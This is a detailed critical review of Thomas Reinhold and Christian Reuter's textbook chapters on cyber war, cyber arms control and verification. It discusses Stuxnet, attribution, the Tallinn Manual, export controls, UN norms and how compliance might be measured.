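# Thomas Reinhold's chapters in the textbook "Information Technology for Peace and Security"

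## The textbook and its account of cyber war and cyber peace

*Information Technology for Peace and Security* (2019), edited by Christian Reuter, is a university textbook on the role of computers, networks and software in war and in keeping the peace. It is meant for students of computer science, information systems, peace research and political science. Reuter heads Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC), a research group founded at the Technical University of Darmstadt in 2017. The book developed alongside a lecture course at Darmstadt. *Teaching Peace Informatics* (Reuter, Riebe and colleagues, 2024) reports attendance of 50 to 150 for the course. The textbook's second edition came out in 2024 and has 31 authors (PEASEC, 2024).

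Thomas Reinhold, who trained in computer science and psychology, wrote the following chapters with Reuter. He reprinted the three older ones in his dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023).

| Chapter | 2019 edition | 2024 edition | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Cyber War to Cyber Peace | 7 | 7 | 6 (from page 41) |
| Arms Control and its Applicability to Cyberspace | 10 | 10 | 8 (from page 69) |
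| Verification in Cyberspace | 12 | 11 | 17 (from page 249) |
| Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons | none | 16 | 14 (earlier version of 2022) |

Dominik Herrmann wrote the chapter on cyber espionage and cyber defence in both editions, so Reinhold and Reuter discuss espionage only where they need it for their own argument.

Eight of the twelve publications in the dissertation are peer-reviewed papers, and the 2022 text on artificial intelligence went through blind review for an edited book. Reinhold distinguishes these from the three textbook chapters of 2019, which he describes as written for an educational book to provide terms and an overview. He states that he wrote every section of the three chapters and did the analysis, while Reuter helped refine the argument and structure. Reuter also edited the book and supervised the dissertation.

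Marion Birch reviewed the first edition for the journal *Medicine, Conflict and Survival* and recommended the book to students and to readers outside IT. PEASEC's *Rezension zum Lehrbuch ‚Information Technology for Peace and Security‘* quotes her recommendation.

### Crime, espionage, sabotage and war

*From Cyber War to Cyber Peace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) opens with Stuxnet, a piece of malware (malicious software) discovered in June 2010 on the control computers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The program had entered the plant, which had no internet connection, on an infected USB stick and had been tampering with the centrifuges for several years. Building it took a lot of money and detailed knowledge of the plant, which pointed to a state. Reinhold and Reuter treat it as settled that US and Israeli military and intelligence services were behind it, citing accounts from 2012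 and 2014.

Malware gets into computer systems through flaws. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that is not yet publicly known, so no fix exists. Anyone who wants to keep using the exploit therefore has a reason to keep the flaw secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) held a zero-day exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue. Thieves stole and leaked it, and in 2017 attackers, allegedly North Korean, built it into WannaCry, malware that encrypted hard drives around the world and demanded a ransom.

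Reinhold and Reuter sort such incidents first by who ordered them. If no government did, the attack is a crime, and police handle it under agreements such as the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. If a government did, the attack falls under foreign policy and international law, and the attacker's aim also matters. Spies target a system's confidentiality, saboteurs want to weaken the system, and armed forces pursue a strategic goal. Reinhold and Reuter tell these apart by the damage already done, which can range from theft to a temporary shutdown to the destruction of machines.

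Under this classification, Stuxnet was sabotage by states. But the earliest account the authors cite of who did it came two years after its discovery, and the tampering had begun years before that. Classifying an incident this way requires knowing who was responsible, which is often unknown.

The culprit's purpose is also hard to determine. Spies and saboteurs break in with similar methods and tools, and their attacks differ mainly in the payload, the part of the malware that carries out the attacker's aim once inside. A payload can copy files or, as in the 2012 attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco, disable thousands of PCs. An intruder who came to copy files could presumably load a destructive payload later. Most of the tools are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A security tester, a thief of credit card numbers and a military unit may all break in with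 much the same software.

### How far the build-up has gone

The authors worry about the militarisation of cyberspace, the build-up of military units, doctrines and offensive tools for use in computer networks. To show its extent, they rely on a count by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which found that at least 47 states ran military cyber programmes in 2013, ten of them with nominally offensive aims. The figures were six years old in the first edition and are eleven years old in the second, where the authors add only that the situation has presumably changed.

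Reinhold had looked for a newer count, but he reports in his dissertation that nobody has repeated the study on the same scale. He uses two other counts instead: a Wikipedia list of 66 states that declare military cyber programmes, and a Council on Foreign Relations database of 47 states suspected of having sponsored cyber operations since 2005. The earlier study also arrived at 47, but this is a coincidence, because it counted states with cyber programmes rather than suspected sponsors of operations. The difference between the study's 47 and Wikipedia's 66 does not reliably show growth, because the two lists come from different compilers with different methods.

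The individual cases are better evidence. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that in 2012 President Obama told his military and intelligence chiefs to list the most important potential targets in cyberspace and develop means of disrupting or destroying them. NATO brought cyber defence under its collective defence clause in 2016. Germany had kept a unit of about 60 people for offensive network operations since 2006, and at the end of 2017 its defence ministry gathered the armed forces' IT and cyber units into an organisation on the same level as the army and navy. In 2019 the authors gave this organisation's size as 13,800 posts, and in 2024 they give it as 16,000 personnel, so they did update some figures.

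They also updated their table of incidents with presumed state involvement. In the first edition it had 14 entries, starting with the 2007 attacks on Estonian government and bank websites. It now has 26 and runs to 2023, though one incident, an Iranian break-in at a US federal agency, is listed twice. In a footnote, Reinhold and Reuter warn that the alleged actors were mostly named by intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, which seldom show their evidence and may have political motives.

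The added entries differ from Stuxnet in that none involves physical damage. They include the theft of research from universities, an attempt to steal 14.5 million dollars from a Maltese bank, and a break-in at the Norwegian parliament's email system. The longer table is convincing evidence that states are active in other people's networks. But it is weaker evidence of cyber war than the shorter table, because most of the new material is espionage or theft by the authors' own distinctions.

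### What counts as an armed attack

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other (Article 2(4)) and allows them to defend themselves against an armed attack (Article 51). Reinhold and Reuter ask what these terms mean in cyberspace, where territorial borders matter little and weapons are data that anyone can copy. States also disagree about what needs protecting. The United States and Western Europe see cyberspace as machines and networks, and security as keeping these intact. Russia and China include the information itself, so their idea of security extends to controlling what people can read and publish. Reinhold and Reuter find this view hard to reconcile with human rights.

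The best-known attempt at an answer is the Tallinn Manual of 2013, a non-binding set of 95 rules written by experts whom NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence brought together. A second version, from 2017, covers peacetime more fully. The experts judged cyber attacks by the standard of ordinary weapons, defining an armed attack as cyber activities that "proximately result in death, injury, or significant destruction".

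Reinhold and Reuter object that the scope, timing and form of the damage are too unlike those of conventional weapons. Malware can spread to systems that nobody targeted, in countries outside the conflict. Inactive copies of Stuxnet turned up on tens of thousands of computers worldwide. Malware can also work unnoticed for a long time or act indirectly through a subsystem, leaving no visible damage to attribute to anyone. They also mention that cloud storage scatters data across many countries, that attackers hide behind hijacked computers, and that soldiers are hard to tell from civilians online.

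The point about the form of the damage is a real objection to the test itself. Where the data sit and who sent the malware are questions of jurisdiction and blame, which would be just as hard under any other definition of an armed attack. Two cases from the authors' table would have illustrated the problem of damage better than Stuxnet. The Saudi attack of 2012 left up to 30,000 IT systems useless because the malware deleted files they needed to run. In 2015 an attack on Ukrainian energy companies cut off power to around 700,000 people for several hours. The table lists no deaths or wrecked machinery for either, so a strict reader of the Manual could deny that they were armed attacks, though the governments concerned might disagree.

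The authors follow a 2011 study for the OECD in using a scale from low-level to high-level cyber weapons and judging case by case, rather than offering a test of their own. In practice, the affected state decides how badly it has been hit.

### Measures for peace, and the demands of FIfF

Reinhold and Reuter classify the ways to move from cyber war to cyber peace using a division from the peace researcher Götz Neuneck, who in 2001 distinguished cooperative and declaratory, informational and technical approaches.

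Cooperation means that officials and officers from different states meet, explain their doctrines and train together. The textbook's examples are the European exercises of 2010 and 2012 and a Chinese-American war game of 2012 that non-governmental organisations set up with the armed forces. States could also keep an emergency line open, like the red telephone. Declaratory steps are those a government can take alone, such as limiting the size of its cyber forces or renouncing the first use of cyber weapons. The informational approach builds on computer emergency response teams, which collect reports of incidents and warn each other, and on laws that oblige companies to report incidents. The technical measures listed are the exchange of log data, better detection of attacks and their origin, ways of representing borders and neutral objects in a network, and sensors for checking compliance with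 a disarmament treaty.

The authors admit that governments make declarations for political reasons and can break them. They place what hope they have in technical measures, because people designed cyberspace and can redesign it. Yet they give these measures only one paragraph, much of which lists research still to be done. On arms control and verification (practical checks that parties keep an agreement), they wrote in 2019 that states lacked the will to cooperate. In 2024 they added that convincing concepts are lacking too, which is odd because Reinhold had proposed several in his dissertation a year earlier.

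The Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Societal Responsibility (FIfF), a German association, proposes a much more radical programme. Its Cyberpeace campaign makes 14 demands. It wants states to give up offensive and pre-emptive strikes, confine themselves to defence and disarm completely, keeping only tools for protecting systems and finding flaws. States should not answer a cyber attack with conventional weapons. The rules of the Geneva Convention should extend to cyberspace, so that attacking the infrastructure people need to live becomes a war crime. Anyone who finds a security flaw should have to report it, so that no intelligence service can keep it open. In domestic politics, the campaign calls for democratic control over cyber strategies, no prosecution of online protest, and public support for open-source software.

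FIfF argues that cyber weapons are anonymous, that nobody can control them once they are released, and that they are expensive, because states pay large sums to keep security flaws open that criminals then also find. EternalBlue and WannaCry support the last two points. FIfF's claim that cyber weapons are about as dangerous and inhumane as biological and chemical arms has much less support, since no entry in the incident table mentions a death.

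### Do the authors adopt the programme?

FIfF's premise and the authors' own analysis differ on the attribution problem, which is the difficulty of showing promptly and with sound evidence who carried out a cyber attack. Attackers work through chains of hijacked computers, choose hours that suggest another time zone, and may plant false traces.

Still, Reinhold and Reuter give reasons why attribution can succeed. They cite Herbert Lin, who argued in 2011 that it may be enough to identify the network an attack came from, rather than the exact computer. A complicated operation also takes time to prepare and run, which lets defenders collect data and interpret it in light of the political situation. The US company Mandiant traced a long series of attacks to a Chinese army unit in this way.

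In the dissertation, Reinhold draws on a 2018 paper he wrote with Sven Herpig to describe attribution as a combination of technical traces, intelligence and a judgement about who stood to gain. Technical traces alone are not enough, because the attacker may be in a different country from the attacking computer. Intelligence can fill the gap, but a government that publishes it may lose the source. Attribution is therefore slow and open to dispute, but Reinhold says that believing it impossible is one of the mistakes made by experts who lack technical knowledge.

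The chapter ends with FIfF's demand against conventional responses to cyber attacks, on the grounds that their source cannot be identified. The changes between editions are oddly inconsistent on this point. The 2019 edition said that identifying the real perpetrator is "impossible", which the 2024 edition softened to "hard". But where the 2019 edition said that a source cannot be "clearly identified", the 2024 edition drops "clearly", which makes the claim stronger. Yet the chapter's incident table lists an alleged actor in every row.

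The authors attribute the closing list to FIfF, introducing it as their own measures "more programmatically put (by FIfF)", but the two lists differ in content. The authors' measures amount to talking, sharing information, voluntary restraint and research, whereas FIfF wants disarmament and legal bans. Elsewhere, the authors make such demands without attributing them to FIfF. For example, they write in their own voice that the low threshold for military action online makes the abolition of all cyber weapons necessary.

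They do not object to any of the 14 demands, although their own analysis gives grounds for a serious objection. They hold that no sensible technical line separates defensive from offensive capability, so armed forces can declare themselves purely defensive but cannot be shown to be so. Because FIfF exempts defensive hacking tools, a state could therefore disarm on FIfF's terms and keep a good part of its arsenal. PEASEC's *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)* lists Reinhold as the campaign's "Campaigner" in 2015, which the authors do not mention in the chapter. They seem to share the programme's aims without having checked all its premises against their own analysis.

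The demand about conventional weapons does not need so strong a premise. A state that invokes self-defence has to identify its attacker promptly, and Reinhold and Reuter argue that nobody can trace an attack through several hijacked machines both quickly and with forensic reliability. That is a good reason not to launch missiles in the first week, but it does not rule out a response after a year of careful investigation. A general ban would therefore need another justification, perhaps the danger of escalation.

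### The forecast and the war in Ukraine

In 2019 the two authors predicted that an all-destructive cyber war would probably never happen, because states depend on each other too much, and that armed forces would use cyber weapons mainly alongside conventional ones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this prediction. The second edition covers the war only in one sentence of the main text and one row of the table, on Russian attacks against Ukrainian agencies that collect evidence of war crimes. The two authors discuss the war more fully in a peer-reviewed study published in German in 2023, which Reinhold includes in translation in his dissertation.

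They compare the course of the war with two rival expectations, neither of which fits very well. Some experts had thought that cyber operations would serve mainly to gather intelligence, others that they would largely replace troops. At the start, attackers flooded Ukrainian government websites with requests until they failed, and disabled terminals of the KA-Sat satellite network with manipulated software. The satellite attack must have taken months to prepare. It disrupted the Ukrainian military's communications until the Starlink satellite network filled the gap. It also damaged terminals outside Ukraine, which the authors think Russia knowingly accepted. After that, Russia relied on conventional force, even in its campaign against power and other infrastructure from mid-2022 on.

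The forecast was mostly right. If anything, it overestimated cyber weapons, which accompanied the conventional ones effectively only at the beginning. The explanation held up less well. Reinhold and Reuter had based it on international dependence, but in the study they point instead to practical obstacles. Russia had planned for a short war and had prepared little beyond that. The effect of a missile on a building is also easier to predict than that of malware on a network. Dependence did matter tactically, because malware released in haste might have spread to Russia's own systems, and Russian troops were reportedly using Ukrainian phone networks themselves.

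They had not foreseen that civilians would take part. Ukraine recruited volunteers into an "IT Army", groups such as Anonymous attacked Russian systems, and other hackers sided with Russia. All this evidence comes from one war and from public sources, mostly news media and security company reports, which Reinhold describes as hard to verify and sometimes partisan.

Two details of the second edition seem odd given the study. The updated incident table omits the KA-Sat attack, the study's clearest case of a cyber weapon used to support an invasion. The authors also cut the 2019 edition's statement that there had been no full-blown cyber war so far, although it was still true according to their own findings.

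Since armed forces cannot improvise good cyber weapons during a war, Reinhold and Reuter expect them to break into foreign systems in peacetime and keep back doors there for later use. Even a state with a defensive strategy might do this, and any state that did would have another reason to keep security flaws secret. Such a back door does no visible damage until somebody uses it, and it would count as espionage by the chapter's own standard.

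## What arms control is and why it is hard to apply to cyberspace

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, define arms control as unilateral measures, treaties between two or more states, and informal regimes that limit or reduce certain categories of weapons or military operations. Their purpose must be a stable military balance that makes large-scale war less likely. The definition comes from a 2004 article by Guido den Dekker.

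States use arms control to prevent war, for example by slowing arms races and removing reasons to strike first. They also use it to limit death and destruction if war breaks out anyway, and to save the money that an arms race would cost.

Arms control does not require disarmament. Two states may even agree on a limit above what either currently owns, and then build up to it. That can still make both safer, because each knows the other's limit and has less reason to fear a secret build-up. But they will only be reassured if each can count the other's weapons.

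### What past treaties teach

The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits all nuclear tests except those underground. It made new weapons harder to develop but did not limit existing arsenals. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from 1988, went further by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their missiles of certain ranges, along with the launchers, and to let each other's inspectors in to check. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that arms control proceeds in steps, from a minimum everybody can accept to stricter prohibitions.

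Arms control agreements also often lapse. When the first edition came out in 2019, the United States had just announced that it would leave the INF Treaty, and the authors expected New START, which limits long-range nuclear weapons, to last until at least 2021. The second edition records that both parties left the INF Treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. Russia also withdrew that year from the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and New START expired in February 2026. The authors' table of measures still lists the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as an example, without mentioning that the United States withdrew in 2002. The Wilson Center suggests that this withdrawal began the unravelling of arms control.

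The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has been more successful. Its members had to declare their stocks and destroy them under international supervision by 2012. They missed the deadline, but the second edition notes that in the summer of 2023 the supervising organisation reported that all declared stocks had been destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 also bans a whole category of weapons, but it has no provisions for verifying compliance, and an attempt to add some failed in 2001.

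These precedents are less encouraging for cyberspace than the authors suggest. The treaties show that states can move forward in steps when they are controlling something that can be detected, counted or sampled, such as a nuclear explosion, a missile or a chemical. It is doubtful whether software gives them such an object.

Preventive arms control is meant to act while a technology is still in research and development. Its proponents assess the dangers and try to bring the technology under existing treaties, draft new rules, and slow the spread of destabilising knowledge. It is too late to do this for cyber weapons as a whole, since Stuxnet was already in use before 2010. But programmers keep writing new exploits and payloads, and a preventive rule could still restrict these before anyone uses them, provided the parties agree on which programs it covers.

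### Which measures could carry over

Reinhold and Reuter name five things that established measures rely on and that cyberspace denies. The parties have to be able to:

- limit or reduce the number of weapons, although anyone can copy a program at almost no cost;
- tell civilian from military use, although most of the tools are dual-use;
- tell defence from offence, although defenders need to know how to break in;
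- assign responsibility for what happens, which runs into the attribution problem;
- monitor whether the others comply, although a cyber weapon fits on a laptop.

The chapter also lists 13 forms of arms control. It does not say which could work for software, but its five conditions largely determine the answer.

| Form | What it involves | Could it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical | Demilitarised regions | No: data have no fixed place |
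| Structural | Armed forces built for defence | No: the same tools serve both purposes |
| Technology-related | Limiting, destroying or marking weapons | No: hidden copies may remain |
| Verification | Inspections, exchange of data | Partly: inspectors cannot count copies |
| Proliferation-related | Export bans, secure storage | Partly: a leak defeats them |
| Trade-related | Licences for producers and dealers | Partly: they bind only the legal market |
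| Actor-related | Rules for particular groups | Partly: groups can hide who they are |
| Operational | Limits on manoeuvres and provocation | Partly: only for activities others can see |
| Application-related | Bans on certain weapons or methods | Yes, if victims can identify the attacker |
| Target-related | Protection of civilian targets | Yes, on the same condition |
| Declaratory | Renouncing first use | Yes, but only as a promise |
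| Interstate cooperation | Coordination between agencies | Yes |
| Information exchange | Openness about production and trade | Yes, except for secret exploits |

So rules about conduct carry over to cyberspace better than rules about objects. Even openness is limited, though, because a zero-day exploit may be useless once its owner has shown it to anyone, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. For this reason, the first edition called all cyber weapons "one-shot weapons". The second edition applies the term only to zero-day exploits, which is more accurate. As Reinhold points out in his dissertation, most known incidents involve flaws that were already public but that the victims had not yet fixed.

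A treaty would also need an organisation to run it. The organisations that have managed the internet's technical development do not represent the world's states, and attempts to hand the task to the UN's International Telecommunication Union have failed. There is also no accepted body to investigate attacks, and an investigation would usually need malware samples and sensitive log data from the victim.

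### What counts as a cyber weapon

According to the European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020), even the word "cyber" has no agreed meaning, which has been a major barrier to agreements. "Weapon" is almost as hard to define. Peter Sommer and Ian Brown, in a study for the OECD, define a weapon as "directed force", meaning that its user can control its release, can reasonably foresee its effects, and will not harm himself, his friends or innocent third parties.

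A lot of malware fails this test, but so do some weapons that states already restrict. Cluster bombs can leave unexploded bomblets that kill civilians years later, and the wind can blow poison gas back over the troops who released it. A treaty that used this definition would exempt the most indiscriminate weapons.

Other definitions depend on the attacker's intent or the damage done. Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney, for instance, ask whether somebody uses or designs the code to threaten or cause harm. Investigators can try to answer that after an attack, but an export official reviewing a program cannot know what the buyer will do with it. In the second edition, Reinhold and Reuter add the objection that such definitions fail for prevention because they depend on the weapon having been used.

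The two authors proposed an alternative in 2021, which Reinhold reprints in his dissertation. An official goes through 16 technical parameters of a program, such as whether its makers tailored it to a particular target, whether an operator can steer it, and whether it has a "kill switch" that stops it from spreading. The possible answers are yes, no, partially and unknown. They feed into seven indicators:

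- how the program spreads;
- how far it acts on its own;
- how well people can control it or intervene;
- what supporting infrastructure it needs;
- how good its means of breaking in are;
- what its payload does;
- what unintended effects it may have.

There is no total score. The official weighs the answers case by case, and each state sets its own threshold.

One of the test cases is TRITON, which investigators discovered in 2017 in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It attacked the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. Its makers wrote it for one manufacturer's controllers and for this plant's configuration, and the intruders operated it by hand. With the safety system disabled, further malware could have caused an accident that injured people. Reinhold and Reuter therefore classify TRITON as a cyber weapon. They do not classify Emotet as one. Criminals spread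 this costly malware mainly by email, and its operators sold access to infected machines. Emotet used known flaws, infected whatever it could reach, and gave its operators no manual control over individual machines.

Unlike the definitions based on intent or damage, this model can be used before an attack, but the test cases support the model only weakly. The authors chose two programs that probably counted as weapons and one that probably did not, and they describe the test as an illustration rather than a validation. They also relied on reports that analysts wrote after the incidents. They argue that an export authority could have demanded the same details earlier, which is plausible for a company that wants an export licence but not for a military unit writing malware for its own use, since it does not apply for one.

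A more serious problem with the verdict on Emotet is that if precision and control make a program a weapon, carelessness counts against classifying it as one. The authors accept this for NotPetya, destructive malware that spread in 2017 with the help of the stolen EternalBlue exploit, and conclude that it presumably does not qualify. That gap might be acceptable in an export rule, but not in a treaty meant to limit damage in war, because malware that spreads indiscriminately may do the most harm to civilians. The assessment also still depends partly on intent, because one of its 16 parameters is whether the developers worked towards strategic goals, which code alone will rarely show.

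### The first steps

Reinhold and Reuter end their chapter with the measures states have tried so far and admit that not all of them meet the criteria of arms control. Export rules come closest because they at least cover the tools.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 the group added "intrusion software" to its control list. The term means software that is designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a system's protections, and that extracts or changes data or makes the system run instructions from outside. Because the definition is based on what a program can do, officials can apply it before any attack, but it doesn't distinguish a spy's program from a security tester's.

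Each member decides how to apply the list, and their practices differ. Germany generally approves exports to EU and NATO countries. For other exports, it considers the buyer, the likely purpose and the stability of the destination country. Even strict export rules do not stop a government from building cyber weapons at home.

The European Union wanted a more uniform system, with a catch-all clause for products not on any list and more attention to human rights. The first edition describes this as a 2018 proposal that the EU institutions were still discussing. The second edition drops the mention of the discussions but still presents it as a proposal, although it had become law three years earlier as Regulation 2021/821.

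In the United Nations, states have instead negotiated over how they should behave. In 2015 a group of governmental experts agreed on voluntary norms. Under these norms, a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, attack another state's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online. It should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. The attack on Ukrainian energy companies came later that year. The next group broke up in 2017, partly because its members could not agree on how international law limits a state's response to an attack.

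In 2018 Russia and the United States put rival resolutions to the UN General Assembly. Russia wanted a working group open to all members, and the United States wanted another group of experts. The UN set up both, and both produced consensus reports in 2021. The second edition stops at the rival resolutions and still calls the 2015 group the last successful one. Reinhold knew about the experts' report, because he and Reuter cite it in their study of the war in Ukraine. A later working group adopted its final report in July 2025, and states agreed on a permanent successor called the Global Mechanism.

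The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia and the United States, works on confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust through information exchange, contacts and voluntary restraint. Its predecessor developed these measures during the Cold War. In 2013 and 2016, OSCE members agreed to name contact points for cyberspace, update the contact details every year and report changes within 30 days, so that officials can reach each other quickly when something looks like an attack.

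All this is voluntary and concerns governments' political behaviour rather than their armed forces, but Reinhold and Reuter value it highly because it keeps opponents talking. They also note that Cold War talks sometimes began with how to prevent weapons accidents, an interest all states shared. The theft of EternalBlue suggests a similar topic for cyberspace, though Reinhold and Reuter do not propose it.

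France's Paris Call of 2018 is a non-binding text with nine objectives, including protection for the "public core of the Internet". It also opposes companies hacking back at their attackers. According to the chapter, 57 states had signed at the time of publication, but Russia, China and the United States had not. The second edition omits the United States' declaration of support in 2021. The Commonwealth's declaration, also from 2018, commits its members to "limit the circumstances" in which anyone may intentionally disrupt communication networks, but does not specify those circumstances.

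### Is cyber arms control possible at all?

Burgers and Robinson (2018), in *Keep Dreaming*, think a state would harm itself by restricting cyber weapons on its own. It would give up its share of a market worth tens of billions of dollars, drive its experts abroad and weaken its defences, since research on zero-day exploits helps to protect systems as well as to attack them. The restrictions would probably fail anyway. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and controlled its export, but opponents published the code of a banned program as a book and printed an encryption algorithm on a T-shirt.

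Burgers and Robinson argue that joint action would work no better, because each state would gain by cheating and nobody could show who had cheated. They do not expect public pressure either, since cyber weapons have caused no trauma like the gas attacks of the First World War.

Others had been more hopeful. Dittrich and Boening (2017), in *More security in cyber space*, concede that conventional arms control is hard to apply at present and that some key players like things as they are, but they think a long diplomatic process could change this. Mutschler and Dickow (2018), in *Taming cyber warfare*, believe that states can learn to see their interests differently, as they did in the Cold War, and establish norms against certain attacks, though they do not promise a treaty banning cyber weapons. Reinhold (2019) also took the hopeful side. His *Myth #11*, in a collection of 50 internet myths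 edited by Kettemann and Dreyer (2019), treats the impossibility of arms control in cyberspace as a myth. Schulze (2020), in *The State of Cyber Arms Control*, found little practical progress.

Reinhold, Helene Pleil and Reuter then interviewed ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland about this question in December 2021 and January 2022. The obstacles the experts mentioned most often were a lack of political will and a lack of definitions, followed by dual use and the difficulty of checking compliance. Some doubted that there is such a thing as a cyber weapon. One explained that governments are still finding out what cyber tools can do for them, and fear that a rival would sign a treaty and cheat. Burgers and Robinson make much the same argument.

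The three researchers conclude that controlling the technology will not work and that states should prohibit certain actions and outcomes instead. This conclusion counts against the 2021 model, which is meant to make such control possible. In the interview study they mention the model only as one of a few technical approaches, none of which has international acceptance, but in the textbook a year later Reinhold and Reuter call it "effective".

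A ban on conduct avoids much of the case against arms control. Burgers and Robinson include the use of weapons in their definition of control, but their economic arguments are about development and trade. No country would lose its security industry by promising not to attack power grids. Their point about cheating still applies, because a state can break such a promise and deny it. The interview study gives some reason for optimism, since investigators now regularly attribute attacks, which seemed close to impossible a decade earlier. Attribution is still slow, so a ban might be less likely to deter a state that wants an immediate advantage than one that fears being identified later.

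Reinhold and his colleagues acknowledge that ten interviews cannot settle the question. They interviewed mostly political scientists, all from the Global North, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some of these experts had also written parts of the literature that the study compares their views with, so it is not surprising that the two largely agree. The finding about political will deserves more weight, because the experts saw it as a more central problem than it had been in the literature.

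## How compliance could be checked in cyberspace

A state that signs an arms control treaty wants to know whether the others are keeping it. No higher authority can check on them all, so states usually check each other or let an organisation they have all accepted do it. In *Verification in Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) ask which checks could work on computer networks. They are more hopeful than in the chapter on arms control because they think much of the necessary equipment is already in place.

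### The parts of a verification regime

A verification regime starts with an agreement and the rules that follow from it, which may be thresholds, instructions or prohibitions. It also includes the practical checks that the parties allow. The parties may name an authority to decide whether someone has broken the rules, and they settle the consequences in advance.

Nuclear safeguards have all these parts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons may not divert nuclear material to make them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter facilities, count equipment, take samples, measure radiation, and install cameras and seals. The agency reports to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Security Council can impose sanctions.

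The 2015 agreement with Iran also set a numerical limit that inspectors could check. Iran was not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 percent, which is enough for a power station but far too little for a bomb. Reinhold and Reuter stress that every regime depends on political acceptance. This one lost that acceptance when the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began restricting the inspectors' access in 2021. The second edition reflects these events only by describing the agency's work on the agreement in the past tense.

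### Why the authors keep thresholds

The authors, following Götz Neuneck, name four things that inspectors traditionally check: where items are, how many there are, whether a measured property stays within a threshold, and who trades in them.

Location, number and trade are hard to check because, as the chapter on arms control explains, data have no fixed place, anyone can copy a program, and most tools are dual-use. Searching a computer may not help, because a user can hide programs in an encrypted area that looks like unused disk space. Inspectors could count computers instead of programs, but civilians and militaries use the same models.

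The remaining option is to use thresholds, which concern how much a state does with its technology rather than whether it has any. This is a reasonable choice, but the Iranian threshold was useful because the level of enrichment physically affects whether uranium can be used in a bomb. No comparable figure separates peaceful computing from preparations for an attack, and the authors do not propose one.

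### What inspectors could record

Reinhold and Reuter look for things that inspectors can record without altering the monitored computers. Five concern the size of a facility and three concern its use. They leave out processor power and storage capacity because measuring these would require access to every machine. They discuss evasion mainly for anonymisation services and exploits, so most of the last column is inference.

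| What is recorded | What it could show | How intrusive it is | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply and consumption | Size of a site, sudden growth | Low: meters outside the computers | Spread the work over several sites |
| Cooling capacity and heat output | The same, as a cross-check | Low | Rent computers elsewhere |
| Bandwidth and data flow | How much data the site can move and does move | Low: volume only | Use an undeclared line |
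| Links to other networks | New routes to the outside | Moderate: reveals the network's layout | Leave a link undeclared |
| Maintenance staff | Growth of the organisation | Moderate: needs personnel records | Hire contractors |
| Traffic metadata | Who connected to whom, when, and how much data they sent | High: reveals contacts | Attack from an unmonitored network |
| Use of anonymisation services | That someone hid a destination, but not why | High: may need traffic analysis | Disguise the connection |
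| Exploits of known flaws | An attempted break-in and the flaw used | Very high: needs the content | Encode the exploit or use a zero-day exploit |

### Measuring the size of a facility

Data centres already log their power use, cooling and data flow, so a treaty would mainly have to protect the records from manipulation. A single reading reveals little, but comparing readings over several years could show that a state is expanding a site or has opened a new one.

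A fixed limit would soon become too generous, though. Suppose a treaty caps a facility's power supply at 10 kilowatts, a figure the authors use, and the amount of computing possible with the same energy doubles every two and a half years. After ten years, or four doublings, the facility could do 16 times as much computing without breaking the treaty. To keep computing power constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to 625 watts.

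Compliance with even a well-adjusted cap would be weak evidence about attacks. Breaking into a network takes skill and a connection but not necessarily much hardware, and a large military data centre may only handle payroll and logistics. In the first edition, Reinhold and Reuter (2019) said that measures of size cannot reveal clandestine operations. They dropped this warning in 2024, although nothing else in the chapter solves the problem.

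Their real-life example is again Mandiant's investigation of a Chinese army unit. According to both editions, Mandiant's analysts based their conclusion partly on the growth of network capacity they observed in Beijing. But Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) places the unit, known as 61398, in Shanghai, and its evidence of the unit's size is satellite images and an internal memo, not a measurement of growing bandwidth. The images were taken before and after the construction of a 12-storey building, which the analysts thought had room for about 2,000 people. In the memo, China Telecom staff recommended letting the unit run its fibre-optic cables through the company's channels.

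This showed that the unit was large and well connected. To link it to the thefts, Mandiant looked at how the intruders used their attack servers. Over two years, its analysts saw them log in 1,905 times. In more than 97 percent of these cases, the intruders used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant conceded that a second secret organisation could have been doing similar work just outside the unit's gates, but considered this unlikely. A commentator for the Internet Governance Project found the evidence for the location and for an organised unit convincing.

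So once the analysts had traced the traffic to the neighbourhood, size helped them identify the culprit. They would have learned much less from a power meter in the building. Many of the group's control servers were outside China. Of the 849 addresses the servers used, 109 belonged to organisations in the United States.

### Measuring what a facility does

The least intrusive way to monitor use is to log traffic metadata, which include the addresses of sender and recipient, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. Network equipment has to process these metadata anyway.

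Inspectors do not need to know which computer made a connection. If a machine has the address 203.0.113.57 and the log keeps only the network part, 203.0.113.0, an inspector can see which network was involved but not which of its 256 addresses made the connection. This protects secrets, but the inspector also cannot tell a hacking unit from a clerk on the same network.

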